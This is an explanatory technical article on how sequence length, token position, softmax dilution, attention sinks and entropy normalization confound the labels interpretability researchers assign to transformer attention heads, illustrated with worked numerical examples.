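# Sequence length and token position as confounds in interpreting attention heads

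## What an attention head computes and how it gets a label

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Most parts of a layer work on one token at a time, but an attention head computes, for each token, a weighted average of information from the tokens it can access.

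A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers study what individual heads do and name them accordingly. An "induction head" finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. A "retrieval head" attends to the relevant passage in a long text while the model copies or uses it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey the named heads in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* and sort them into four stages, from recalling knowledge to preparing the answer.

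These names are based on measurements, and many of the measurements change with the length of the text or the position of a token, regardless of the head's function. The arithmetic of a single head shows where length and position affect these measurements.

### Queries, keys and weights

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The query is the token that is reading, and a key is a token that it can read from. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the head computes

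$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the raw match between query and key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The middle formula, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so that one query's attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the query token's running vector.

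Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so Vaswani and colleagues set the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes the mask in the limits of the sum, as here.

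A toy head processes the four tokens "The dog chased it", with "it" as the query. Its vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query vector for "it" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Key | Key vector | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | (0, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 | (1, 0) |
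| chased | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 | (1, 1) |
| it | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The weighted average of the value vectors is about (0.83, 0.31), most of it from "dog". The score of "dog" involves only "dog" and "it", but its weight of 0.61 depends on every visible key, because the total includes an exponential for each one.

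Elhage and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021) point out that an attention head has two separable functions. The queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. A plot of attention weights shows only which tokens the head reads from.

### How position gets in

Only the mask in the formula depends on word order. If a model has no mask or other marker of position, shuffling the other tokens leaves a token's output unchanged, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Designers therefore add position encodings. GPT-3 uses learned absolute encodings, which are trained vectors, one for each position, that the model adds to the tokens' vectors before the first layer.

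Rotary encoding, which has since replaced absolute encoding in most models, acts inside the head. It rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its position before taking the dot product. In two dimensions, if the unrotated vectors point at angles $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$ and each position adds a turn of $\varphi$, the dot product is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\theta_q - \theta_k + (i-j)\varphi\big).$$

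The positions affect the score only through their difference, $i-j$, which is why *Translution* (2025) describes rotary scores as depending solely on relative distance. Real heads rotate many pairs of entries this way, each with its own $\varphi$.

A head in a rotary model may still have access to absolute position. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, such a model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for one with learned absolute encodings. They then trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its internal vector. By the middle layers, the predictions were about as accurate as for the model with learned encodings. They conjecture that the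 causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens each query can attend to. Consistent with this, removing the encodings from models without a mask raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

The finding also matters for current models. Many of the open-weight models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which runs to November 2026, use rotary position encoding in the layers that attend to a short local window and no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text.

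### Length, prefix size, position and distance

"Length" can mean several things in a study of attention heads. Sequence length is the total number of tokens in the input. Query position is the place of the reading token, counted from 1. Prefix size is the number of tokens visible to that query, itself included. Query-key distance is how many tokens back from the query a key lies. Adding a fifth token to the example, "The dog chased it home", gives these values:

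| Query | Sequence length | Query position | Prefix size | Distance to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| it | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| home | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Researchers most often measure at the last token of a prompt, because the model produces its answer there. At that token, sequence length, query position and prefix size are the same number, so a study that compares short and long prompts varies all three together. If the evidence is near the start of the prompt, its distance from the last token also grows with prompt length.

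At any earlier token, total length drops out. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and its position. The first layer's heads at position $i$ read only positions up to $i$, and the rest of the layer handles each position separately, so its result at $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer reads those results under the same restriction, and so on to the top. Adding "home", or a further thousand words, therefore changes nothing about "it" in any head of a causal model. (In a model without the mask, such as BERT, it can change everything.)

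A head's score can change with total length in two ways. Either the measured query sits later and has a larger prefix, or the score is an average over queries and the longer text adds more late ones. The second is easy to miss. If a head always spreads its attention evenly, the query at position $i$ gives the first token a weight of $1/i$. Averaged over all queries, the weight on the first token is 0.52 in a text of four tokens and 0.34 in a text of eight, even though the first four queries have identical weights in both texts.

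In some architectures, a query's position does not always determine how many keys it can read. In the *Gallery*, three quarters of the attention layers in Marin's base model read only a 2,048-token window, so queries at positions 5,000 and 50,000 have the same number of keys in those layers. Other models select a limited number of tokens, often 2,048, for each query to read. A study of such a model has to record the number of keys for each layer, since position no longer determines it.

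### The evidence behind a label

The oldest evidence for a head's label is the attention pattern, a plot of which tokens attend to which. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of them apparently related to sentence structure. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to people ("her" to "lawyer"). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) places this work at the start of its history of the field. A plot of the toy head above would show a strong line from "it" to "dog", and someone might call it a pronoun head. But "dog" is also the token two places back and the second token of the text, so this one sentence doesn't show whether the head links pronouns to nouns, attends two tokens back, or attends to the second token.

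Researchers can't inspect attention plots for thousands of heads, so they use summary scores. One is attention entropy, which measures how widely a query's attention is spread. Another is the induction score in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for browsing heads, built at the AI company Anthropic. The score is the head's average attention weight on the query-key pairs that literal copying would connect. In a text of the form A B … A, the second A is the query and B is the key. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) instead sorts attention by location into twelve categories, such as the query's own token, the previous token, a band 17 to 64 tokens back, and the induction target. It first excludes attention sinks, which are tokens that collect much of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. For the median head, the largest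 category held under a quarter of the remaining attention, so naming that head after its top category would leave out most of its attention.

Scoring a head by where it attends can also group different behaviors together. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for computing the width of a line of text and found two further behaviors. When the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first, and it does the same for split words such as "interpret" and "ability". In both examples the head attends to the token just before the query, so a score based only on distance would not distinguish them from the behavior of a head that attends one token back regardless of the text.

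Researchers also check whether a head's attention correlates with the model's behavior, for instance whether its weight on the relevant passage is higher when the model answers correctly. Kadem and Zheng treat attention weights as only correlational evidence, citing experiments where very different weights gave the same predictions and where deleting highly attended tokens often changed little. Prompt length adds to the problem, because if longer prompts are harder and a head's weight on the passage falls as prompts grow, weight and accuracy will correlate even if the head contributes nothing to the answer.

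Ablation tests a head's contribution directly by removing its output and observing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a network. Ablation results can contradict conclusions drawn from attention patterns. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer for tabular data and found two heads in its first layer with almost equally concentrated attention (entropies of 0.22 to 0.24), but only one had a large effect there when ablated. A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one because other heads sometimes compensate for the ablated head.

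Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation such as a head's output, and inserts it into a run on another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and the researcher checks which insertions shift the answer between Rome and Paris. Inserting activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behavior. Patching in the other direction tests whether the behavior needs them. The two tests can give different results. If an answer requires two heads together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

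*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separately tests whether a head's output represents a pattern, whether restoring the head should make the correct answer more likely, and whether removing more and more such heads changes the model's behavior. A label such as "pattern head" could be based on any of these three tests.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers need to know all the differences. If a tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three tokens and "Louvre" into two, every later token shifts by one position, so the prompts differ in token positions as well as in the landmark.

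### Confounds

That extra difference is a confound, a variable that differs along with the one being studied and could produce the observed effect by itself. Suppose a researcher compares 80-token recipes with 400-token contracts and measures the attention weight from the last token to the noun that names the subject. The head ignores content and spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, so the weight on the noun is 1/80 in the recipes and 1/400 in the contracts. The researcher sees five times as much weight in the recipes and labels the head a cooking head, but recipes and contracts of equal length would have shown no difference.

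A suspected confound can also turn out to be harmless. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) related properties of heads to how rare a word is. Tokenizers split rare words into more pieces, so the extra pieces alone might have produced the stronger effects. The paper repeated the experiments using only words with exactly two tokens and found results consistent with the original ones, which is good evidence against that explanation.

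Position was also a possible confound in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which selected tokens for training by their attention entropy. Entropy might have been merely a proxy for how early or late a token came in the response. As a control, the study trained on only the first 20% or only the last 20% of each response, regardless of entropy. Neither reproduced the main results, so entropy is more than a proxy for those two regions. The control doesn't show how much of the effect position accounts for. Measuring that would require comparing high-entropy and low-entropy tokens at the same positions.

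## How a longer context changes attention weights and entropy

A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token less weight in a longer text, as in the recipes and contracts. When a head strongly favors one token, its attention weights also fall and its entropy rises as the text grows, even if the head is still matching the same kind of token.

### Softmax dilution

Suppose a query gives one key the score $s^*$ and the other visible keys the scores $s_j$. The weight on the first key is

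$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

In softmax dilution, each additional key adds a positive term to the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, so $a^*$ falls while $s^*$ stays the same. If the key scores 5, its exponential is about 148.4, and every other key that scores 0 adds 1. With 99 others the weight is 148.4/247.4, or 0.60. With 999 others it is 0.13, and with 9,999 it is 0.015. An attention plot of the longest text would show almost no weight on the key, even though it matches the query as well as it did in the shorter texts.

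*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins, 2025) states the general rule that adding any key lowers the existing weights, even if the new key is a poor match. It credits the softmax case to earlier work by Barbero and colleagues. The size of the drop depends on the new key's score, so neutral filler and competing filler test different things. For example, adding a key that scores 0 can lower an existing weight from 0.600 to 0.597, while adding one that scores 5 lowers the same weight to 0.375.

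Dilution doesn't affect the ratio between two weights, because $a_i/a_j = e^{s_i - s_j}$ involves no other key. If the weights on a target and a comparison token both fall tenfold in a longer text, dilution alone could explain the change. But a change in their ratio means that at least one of their scores has changed. This can easily happen in a real model, since extra text alters the vectors in later layers and may alter the distances between tokens. To keep the target's weight at 0.60 against 9,999 other keys, its score would have to rise from 5 to 9.6.

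### Entropy and its maximum

Attention entropy summarizes all of a query's weights in one number:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j .$$

Entropy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, is 0 when one key has all the weight and $\log k$ when $k$ keys share it equally. Its maximum over $n$ keys is therefore $\log n$. In *Scale-invariant attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) treat entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens attended to, which makes $e^H$ an effective number of tokens. The toy query "it" had an entropy of 1.05 nats out of a possible 1.39, which corresponds to about 2.9 of its four tokens.

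The head in which one key scores 5 and the rest score 0 has an entropy of 2.5 nats over 100 keys, 6.4 over 1,000 and 9.2 over 10,000. Entropy alone would make it look focused in a short text and diffuse in a long one.

### Labels based on raw thresholds

Some studies classify heads by comparing raw entropy with a fixed threshold. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) builds a language model that runs the same five layers six times, and classifies the 100 heads in those layers. A head is labeled "broadcast" if its entropy is above 4.0 nats and "local/sharp" if it is below 1.0. Other criteria identify heads that attend mainly to the previous token or to the query's own token. The paper counts seven broadcast heads (eight in its summary), two local ones, and 86 that fit none of the special classes.

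A query with fewer than 55 visible keys can't reach the broadcast threshold of 4.0 nats, even if it attends to all of them equally, because 4.0 is the logarithm of 54.6. The first two queries in any text count as sharp because their entropy is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the head's score is an average over all queries, a perfectly uniform head qualifies as broadcast only in texts of about 145 tokens or more.

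Even where the "broadcast" label is possible, its meaning varies with sequence length. One of the paper's broadcast heads has an entropy of 4.87. That would be perfectly even attention over 130 keys, but it is 70% of the maximum over 1,024 keys, the length of the training sequences.

None of this undermines the paper's own comparison, because the number of keys is the same each time the layers run over the text. Hegazy and colleagues tested whether heads keep their roles across these repeated runs, and found that the roles were highly stable. The results would be misleading if someone applied the thresholds to short prompts, or compared the counts with those from a model tested at another length. Fixed thresholds on attention weights, including those for retrieval heads, carry a similar risk.

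Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, use a much lower threshold. They split the input into segments, compute a simplified attention pattern between segments of queries and blocks of keys, and take the entropy over blocks instead of tokens. A head is "rigid" if its entropy is at or below $10^{-5}$ in every segment, and "dynamic" otherwise. A rigid head must therefore put more than 99.9999% of its weight on a single block in each segment.

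The same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can assign the classes in advance. Length could account for some of the switching, because a longer input has more segments and a single segment above the threshold is enough to make the head dynamic. Comparing inputs of equal length would show how much of the switching is due to content. The effect of length matters little for the paper's purpose, since it uses the classes to decide how much computation each head gets. The full method ran up to 2.39 times faster than ordinary attention on inputs beyond 100,000 tokens, with small losses in quality.

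### Correcting for the number of keys

The usual correction divides entropy by its maximum, $\log n$, to give a value between 0 and 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses this normalized entropy by default, to remove the growth in raw entropy that comes from longer context alone. The paper also tries two alternatives. Top-$k$ entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1, and takes the entropy of those. Fixed-position entropy does the same with the weights on a fixed set of positions, here the first 256.

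Three simple heads show how the measures respond to length. The first attends equally to every token, the second is the head that gives one key a score of 5 and the rest a score of 0, and the third splits its attention equally between two tokens.

| Head | Keys | Raw entropy | Divided by log n | Top-16 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all keys | 100 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| Even over all keys | 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
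| One key at 5, rest at 0 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| One key at 5, rest at 0 | 10,000 | 9.15 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Split between two tokens | 100 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Split between two tokens | 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Dividing by $\log n$ cancels the effect of length only for the head that attends evenly. For the head with one preferred key, it corrects too little, and normalized entropy rises from 0.55 to 0.99 even though no score changes. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that the normalized entropy of any softmax head approaches 1 as the number of keys grows, as long as the scores stay within fixed bounds. Normalized entropy can therefore rise without the head becoming less selective in what it matches.

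The same division overcorrects for the two-token head. Its entropy is $\log 2$ at any length, provided the two scores are far enough above the rest (a gap of 20 is more than enough at these lengths), but its normalized entropy falls from 0.25 at 16 keys to 0.10 at 1,024. A researcher comparing the normalized values would conclude that the head focuses more sharply in longer texts, although it reads from two tokens in both.

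Overcorrection can also bias comparisons within one text. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* ranks the tokens of each response by normalized entropy and trains on the lowest or highest 20%. Prompts can be up to 1,024 tokens long and responses up to 8,192. A token that splits its attention equally between two others scores 0.11 if it has 500 visible keys and 0.08 if it has 9,000, so the later token is more likely to be placed in the low-entropy group.

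Simple dilution doesn't change top-$k$ entropy, because the ratios among the largest weights don't depend on the rest. For the same reason, the measure can make a head look focused when most of its attention goes to keys outside the top $k$. The head with one preferred key scores 0.56 at both lengths in the table, but at 10,000 keys its top 16 weights add up to only 1.6% of its attention. Reporting the top $k$ keys' share of attention alongside the entropy would reveal this.

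Fixed-position entropy has a constant maximum of $\log 256$, or 5.5 nats, once a query can see 256 tokens. But the first 256 positions get farther from the query as the text grows. For a head that mostly reads nearby tokens, the rescaled entropy then describes only the small share of attention that remains on those positions. Anson and colleagues instead compute entropy within ranges of distance, such as 10 to 100 tokens before the query. This holds the number of keys and their distances constant, though it leaves out attention outside the range.

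A result is more convincing when it holds under several of these definitions. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the low-entropy tokens also concentrated their attention on fewer positions than the high-entropy tokens under the alternative definitions. How far back the two groups attended varied more across definitions, so the paper claims a difference in concentration but not in distance.

Comparing queries with the same number of visible keys avoids the choice altogether, since $\log n$ is then the same for all of them.

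### When to average

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* studies a transformer for tabular data. The heads it examines attend across blocks of a table's columns, so the number of keys is the number of blocks. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of that number, which is 1.39 nats for the dataset with 4 blocks and 3.56 nats for the one with 35. The paper divides entropy by this maximum to compare the two datasets.

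One of its heads then has a normalized entropy of 0.22 on both datasets. Its raw entropy is about 0.30 nats on the small dataset and 0.78 on the large one, or roughly 1.4 and 2.2 effective blocks. The normalized values support the claim that the head is equally selective relative to the number of blocks available, but not that it reads from the same number of blocks.

The study also warns against averaging attention maps before taking the entropy. Suppose a head attends only to block 1 in one sample and only to block 2 in another. Its entropy is 0 in each sample, so its average entropy is 0. But the averaged map is split evenly between the two blocks, so its entropy is $\log 2$. Entropy is concave, so averaging the maps first can only raise the result or leave it unchanged.

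The same rule applies to averaging over heads. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention of all heads in a layer before computing entropy. If each of 32 heads put all its attention on a different token, every head would have an entropy of 0, but their averaged attention would have an entropy of 3.5 nats. A high value in that paper can therefore come from diffuse heads or from focused heads that attend to different tokens, so it can't be used to label any single head.

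In a causal model, the order of averaging and normalizing matters as well. TabPFN's heads have no causal mask across the blocks, so each query has the same maximum. In a causal text of 1,024 tokens, each query has its own. A perfectly even head has an average raw entropy of 5.94 nats over that text, and dividing by $\log 1024$ gives 0.86, as if the head were slightly selective. Dividing each query's entropy by the logarithm of its own prefix size, and averaging afterward, gives the correct value of 1. (The first query has only one key and a maximum of 0, so it has to be left out.)

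### Attention sinks

An attention sink, usually the first token, can dominate all these measures. If the sink has weight $w$, the entropy separates exactly into two parts:

$$H = -w\log w - (1-w)\log(1-w) + (1-w)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy over the remaining keys after rescaling their weights to sum to 1. A large $w$ shrinks the contribution of everything else.

If a query with 1,000 visible keys gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token (the sink) and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 0.54 nats with the sink included and 6.91 nats with it excluded. The thresholds of Hegazy and colleagues would classify the same head as "local/sharp" using the first value and "broadcast" using the second. Both values are valid, since the first describes where all the attention goes and the second describes only how the head distributes what it doesn't send to the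 sink. Reporting $w$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately keeps both pieces of information.

Low entropy also does not indicate which token receives the attention. A head that Xu and colleagues would call rigid might attend to a sink, to the previous token or to a single relevant word. Hegazy and colleagues measure the weight on the previous token separately for this reason. Their sharpest head, with an entropy of 0.30, gives 0.88 of its attention to the token before the query.

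A sink can also hide dilution. In the earlier example, one key scores 5 and the others score 0. If a sink with a score of 10 is added, increasing the number of other keys from 99 to 9,999 lowers the weight of the key that scores 5 from 0.0067 to 0.0046. That is a fall of about a third, compared with a factor of 41 without the sink. The sink's exponential is about 22,000, so the first few thousand ordinary keys barely change the denominator. The sink's own weight drops from 0.99 to 0.68 over the same range. Excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights restores the original fall from 0.60 to 0.015. Given the same scores, a study that includes sinks could therefore report that a head is stable across lengths, while one that excludes them reports a collapse.

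The definition of an entropy measure can implicitly include or exclude an attention sink. Entropy over the first 256 tokens always includes a sink at the first token, while entropy over the tokens 10 to 100 positions before the query excludes it when the query is more than 100 positions after the first token.

### Length-dependent score scaling

Some models counteract dilution by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of keys, $n$. In the method known as LogN or Scalable-Softmax, the factor is $s \log n$, where $s$ is learned in training. Anson and colleagues cite Qwen and Llama 4 among the models that use it.

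This can reverse the expected effect of length. Multiplying the scores in the running example by $\log n/\log 100$ leaves them unchanged at 100 keys and doubles them at 10,000. The weight on the preferred key then rises from 0.60 at 100 keys to 0.64 at 1,000 and 0.69 at 10,000. If the key scores 4 instead of 5, its weight falls from 0.36 at 100 keys to 0.23 at 10,000. With a score of 5, the key's exponential grows as $n^{1.09}$, slightly faster than the number of competitors, while with a score of 4 it grows as $n^{0.87}$, slightly slower. The same multiplier can therefore make attention more concentrated in some heads and more diffuse in others as the context grows.

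Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, work out what decides between these outcomes. For one query, let $N(t)$ be the number of keys whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest, and define

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

$\Lambda$ is large when many keys have scores close to the highest. Hayase and Karakida prove that if the multiplier grows more slowly than $\Lambda$ as the text gets longer, the difference between the two largest weights shrinks to zero. If it grows faster, entropy falls to zero and all the weight goes to one key. In the running example, every competitor scores 5 below the preferred key, so $\Lambda = (\log n)/5$. An unscaled head has a multiplier of 1. $\Lambda$ reaches 1 at about 148 keys, which is also the length at which the preferred key's weight drops to one half.

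Since $\Lambda$ depends on the scores, no single multiplier suits every head or model. Published methods and theories imply multipliers proportional to $(\log n)^{1/2}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida tested a range of exponents for $\log n$ on Qwen-7B-Chat, using books and mathematical text longer than its 8,192-token training window, and exponents of 2 to 2.5 gave the best predictions. When they trained a 124-million-parameter model with a free multiplier for each context length, the learned multipliers fitted an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own scaling, which differed widely between heads.

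Other measures can change with length even when entropy is kept down. Anson and colleagues compared scaling methods on simulated scores and on scores from trained models. LogN lowered entropy in long texts, but the total attention to the last 100 tokens still fell quickly as the text grew. A head labeled "local" because of its weight on recent tokens could therefore lose the label without becoming more diffuse. Their own method adjusts each score by distance. It multiplies the score of a key 1,000 tokens back by about 3.2 and then subtracts 9.2, but hardly changes the scores of the nearest keys. Attention to the last 100 tokens then falls much more slowly.

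Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with $\alpha$-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any key whose score is below a threshold computed from all the scores. Adding a key that scores below this threshold doesn't change the other weights. Entropy in such a head is limited by the number of keys with nonzero weight, so dividing by the logarithm of the number of visible keys would overcorrect, as it did for the two-token head.

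A change in attention weight or entropy with length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these mechanisms the model uses. The scores to compare are the ones that enter the softmax, after any scaling.

### Training length

The length of a model's training sequences also affects its attention entropy. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with maximum sequence lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens, then compared them on texts of the same length. At every evaluation length they tried, models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy and more weights close to zero.

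The second result requires measuring at a fixed length. Muhtar and colleagues count weights below cutoffs such as 0.001, and a query that spreads its attention evenly over more than 1,000 visible keys gives every key a weight below that cutoff. The count would therefore rise with text length through dilution alone. When models are compared on the same texts, a difference in the count reflects a difference in the models.

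The paper partly attributes the effect to softmax, which it describes as producing more peaked distributions over longer sequences. But with fixed scores, a longer sequence dilutes the weights and flattens the distribution. The models also read texts of equal length, so the number of keys can't explain the difference between them. The models trained on longer sequences must have learned to produce different scores, perhaps with larger gaps between relevant and irrelevant keys.

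To keep total computation equal, Muhtar and colleagues trained the models with longer sequences for fewer steps, so the 8,192-token model took about one thirty-second as many steps as the 256-token model. This difference could also affect entropy. Overall model quality is a less likely explanation, because perplexity worsened from 14.5 to 16.3 between the 2,048-token and 8,192-token models while entropy continued to fall.

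Whichever of these caused the effect, an entropy threshold chosen on one model may not suit another, even on identical texts. If a long-context model has fewer heads labeled "broadcast" than a short-context one, the reason may be that its heads do the same jobs with sharper scores.

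## How the number of preceding tokens shows up in a head's output

Softmax dilution changes the vector a head writes as well as the attention weights that researchers measure. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, and an average over many tokens usually has a smaller norm than an average over a few. Later layers read this output, so the number of tokens before a given token can affect how much attention it receives in those layers. An apparent bias toward recent tokens in a later head can therefore come from averaging in an earlier layer. Other heads compute length because the task requires it, so showing that a head's output varies with position does not establish whether the head is computing length for the task or the variation is a side effect of averaging.

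### Why averages shrink

Suppose a head attends evenly to $n$ tokens with value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The squared length of its average is

$$|o|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j |v_j|^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k .$$

If the value vectors point in unrelated directions, the positive and negative products in the second sum cancel on average. If the $n$ terms in the first sum average $\sigma^2$, the average vector has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2/n$ and a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That is $0.71\sigma$ over 2 tokens and $0.14\sigma$ over 50, about one fifth as long. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has length 2.12, which is $3/\sqrt{2}$.

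The derivation assumes that attention is spread evenly across tokens and that the value vectors average to zero, are uncorrelated and have similar lengths. Even attention is realistic in an untrained model, where small random weights make all the scores nearly equal. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, passed sequences of 32 random vectors through an untrained attention block, and the spread of the outputs at position $i$ followed $1/\sqrt{i}$ almost exactly. The assumption about lengths also holds fairly well in trained models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors within a head have similar lengths, except for the first token's. It recommends modeling the first token separately because that token often acts as an attention sink.

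Ordinary text violates the assumption of uncorrelated vectors whenever a word recurs. If 50 tokens consist of five words repeated ten times each, and a word's value vector is the same each time, the head is averaging only five distinct vectors, and its output has a length of $0.45\sigma$ instead of $0.14\sigma$. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) points out that the output doesn't shrink if all the tokens are identical. The size of the effect on random tokens is therefore a poor guide to its size on repetitive text.

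For a head that attends unevenly, the expected squared length becomes $\sigma^2 \sum_j a_j^2$, provided the weights don't depend on the value vectors. The three simple heads from the entropy comparison then behave very differently:

| Head | Output length, 100 keys | Output length, 10,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all keys | 0.10σ | 0.01σ |
| One key at 5, rest at 0 | 0.60σ | 0.018σ |
| Split between two tokens | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |

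The output of the head with one preferred key shrinks the most, by a factor of 34, compared with 10 for the even head. This head writes mostly one value vector at the shorter length and close to an even average at the longer one. The two-token head's output is the same size at both lengths.

### What a shared component changes

Value vectors rarely average to exactly zero. If each is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an unrelated part with typical length $\sigma_u$, averaging over $n$ tokens shrinks only the unrelated parts, and the expected squared length of the output is $|\mu|^2 + \sigma_u^2/n$. With a shared part of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 4, the output has a typical length of 4.12 over 2 tokens and 3.05 over 50. This is a drop of about a quarter, compared with four fifths if there were no shared part.

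The number of preceding tokens now mainly affects the output's direction. For a head averaging over $n$ tokens, the expected cosine similarity between its outputs on two unrelated texts is roughly $|\mu|^2/(|\mu|^2 + \sigma_u^2/n)$, which rises from 0.53 over 2 tokens to 0.97 over 50. Li, Tong and colleagues observed this in a simplified untrained network. After one random feed-forward layer, vectors from different sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.31. Averaging 128 such vectors raised it to 0.98, whereas a second feed-forward layer raised it only to 0.49.

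*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) derives a finite limit for a head's output as the context grows. The limit is an average of the value vectors, weighted by the exponentials of the attention scores. This average can be far from zero, so a head's output is not necessarily close to zero when the text is very long.

Studies that measure the variance of a head's outputs across texts can therefore reach a different conclusion from studies that measure the outputs' norm. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 25 between 2 and 50 tokens, the same factor as with no shared component, but the output keeps most of its norm.

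### What layer normalization does next

Before most layers, a transformer normalizes each token's running vector. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Neither removes differences in the length of a head's output vector, because the model has already added that output to the token's running vector, which does not shrink with prefix size.

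Suppose a token's own vector has length 1 and the head adds a perpendicular vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. After rescaling the sum to length 1, the head's contribution is 0.58 when $n = 2$ and 0.14 when $n = 50$, while the token's own part rises from 0.82 to 0.99. The normalized vector therefore still depends on $n$, through the proportions of its two parts. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) also calculates, for an untrained model, that individual entries of the normalized vector still carry information about position, except when two quantities happen to be equal.

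Normalizing each head's output before adding it to the running vector would remove the difference in length between outputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues built this into 152-million-parameter models, mainly to stop the first token from standing out. The change lowered validation loss, averaged over four training runs, from 2.781 to 2.742.

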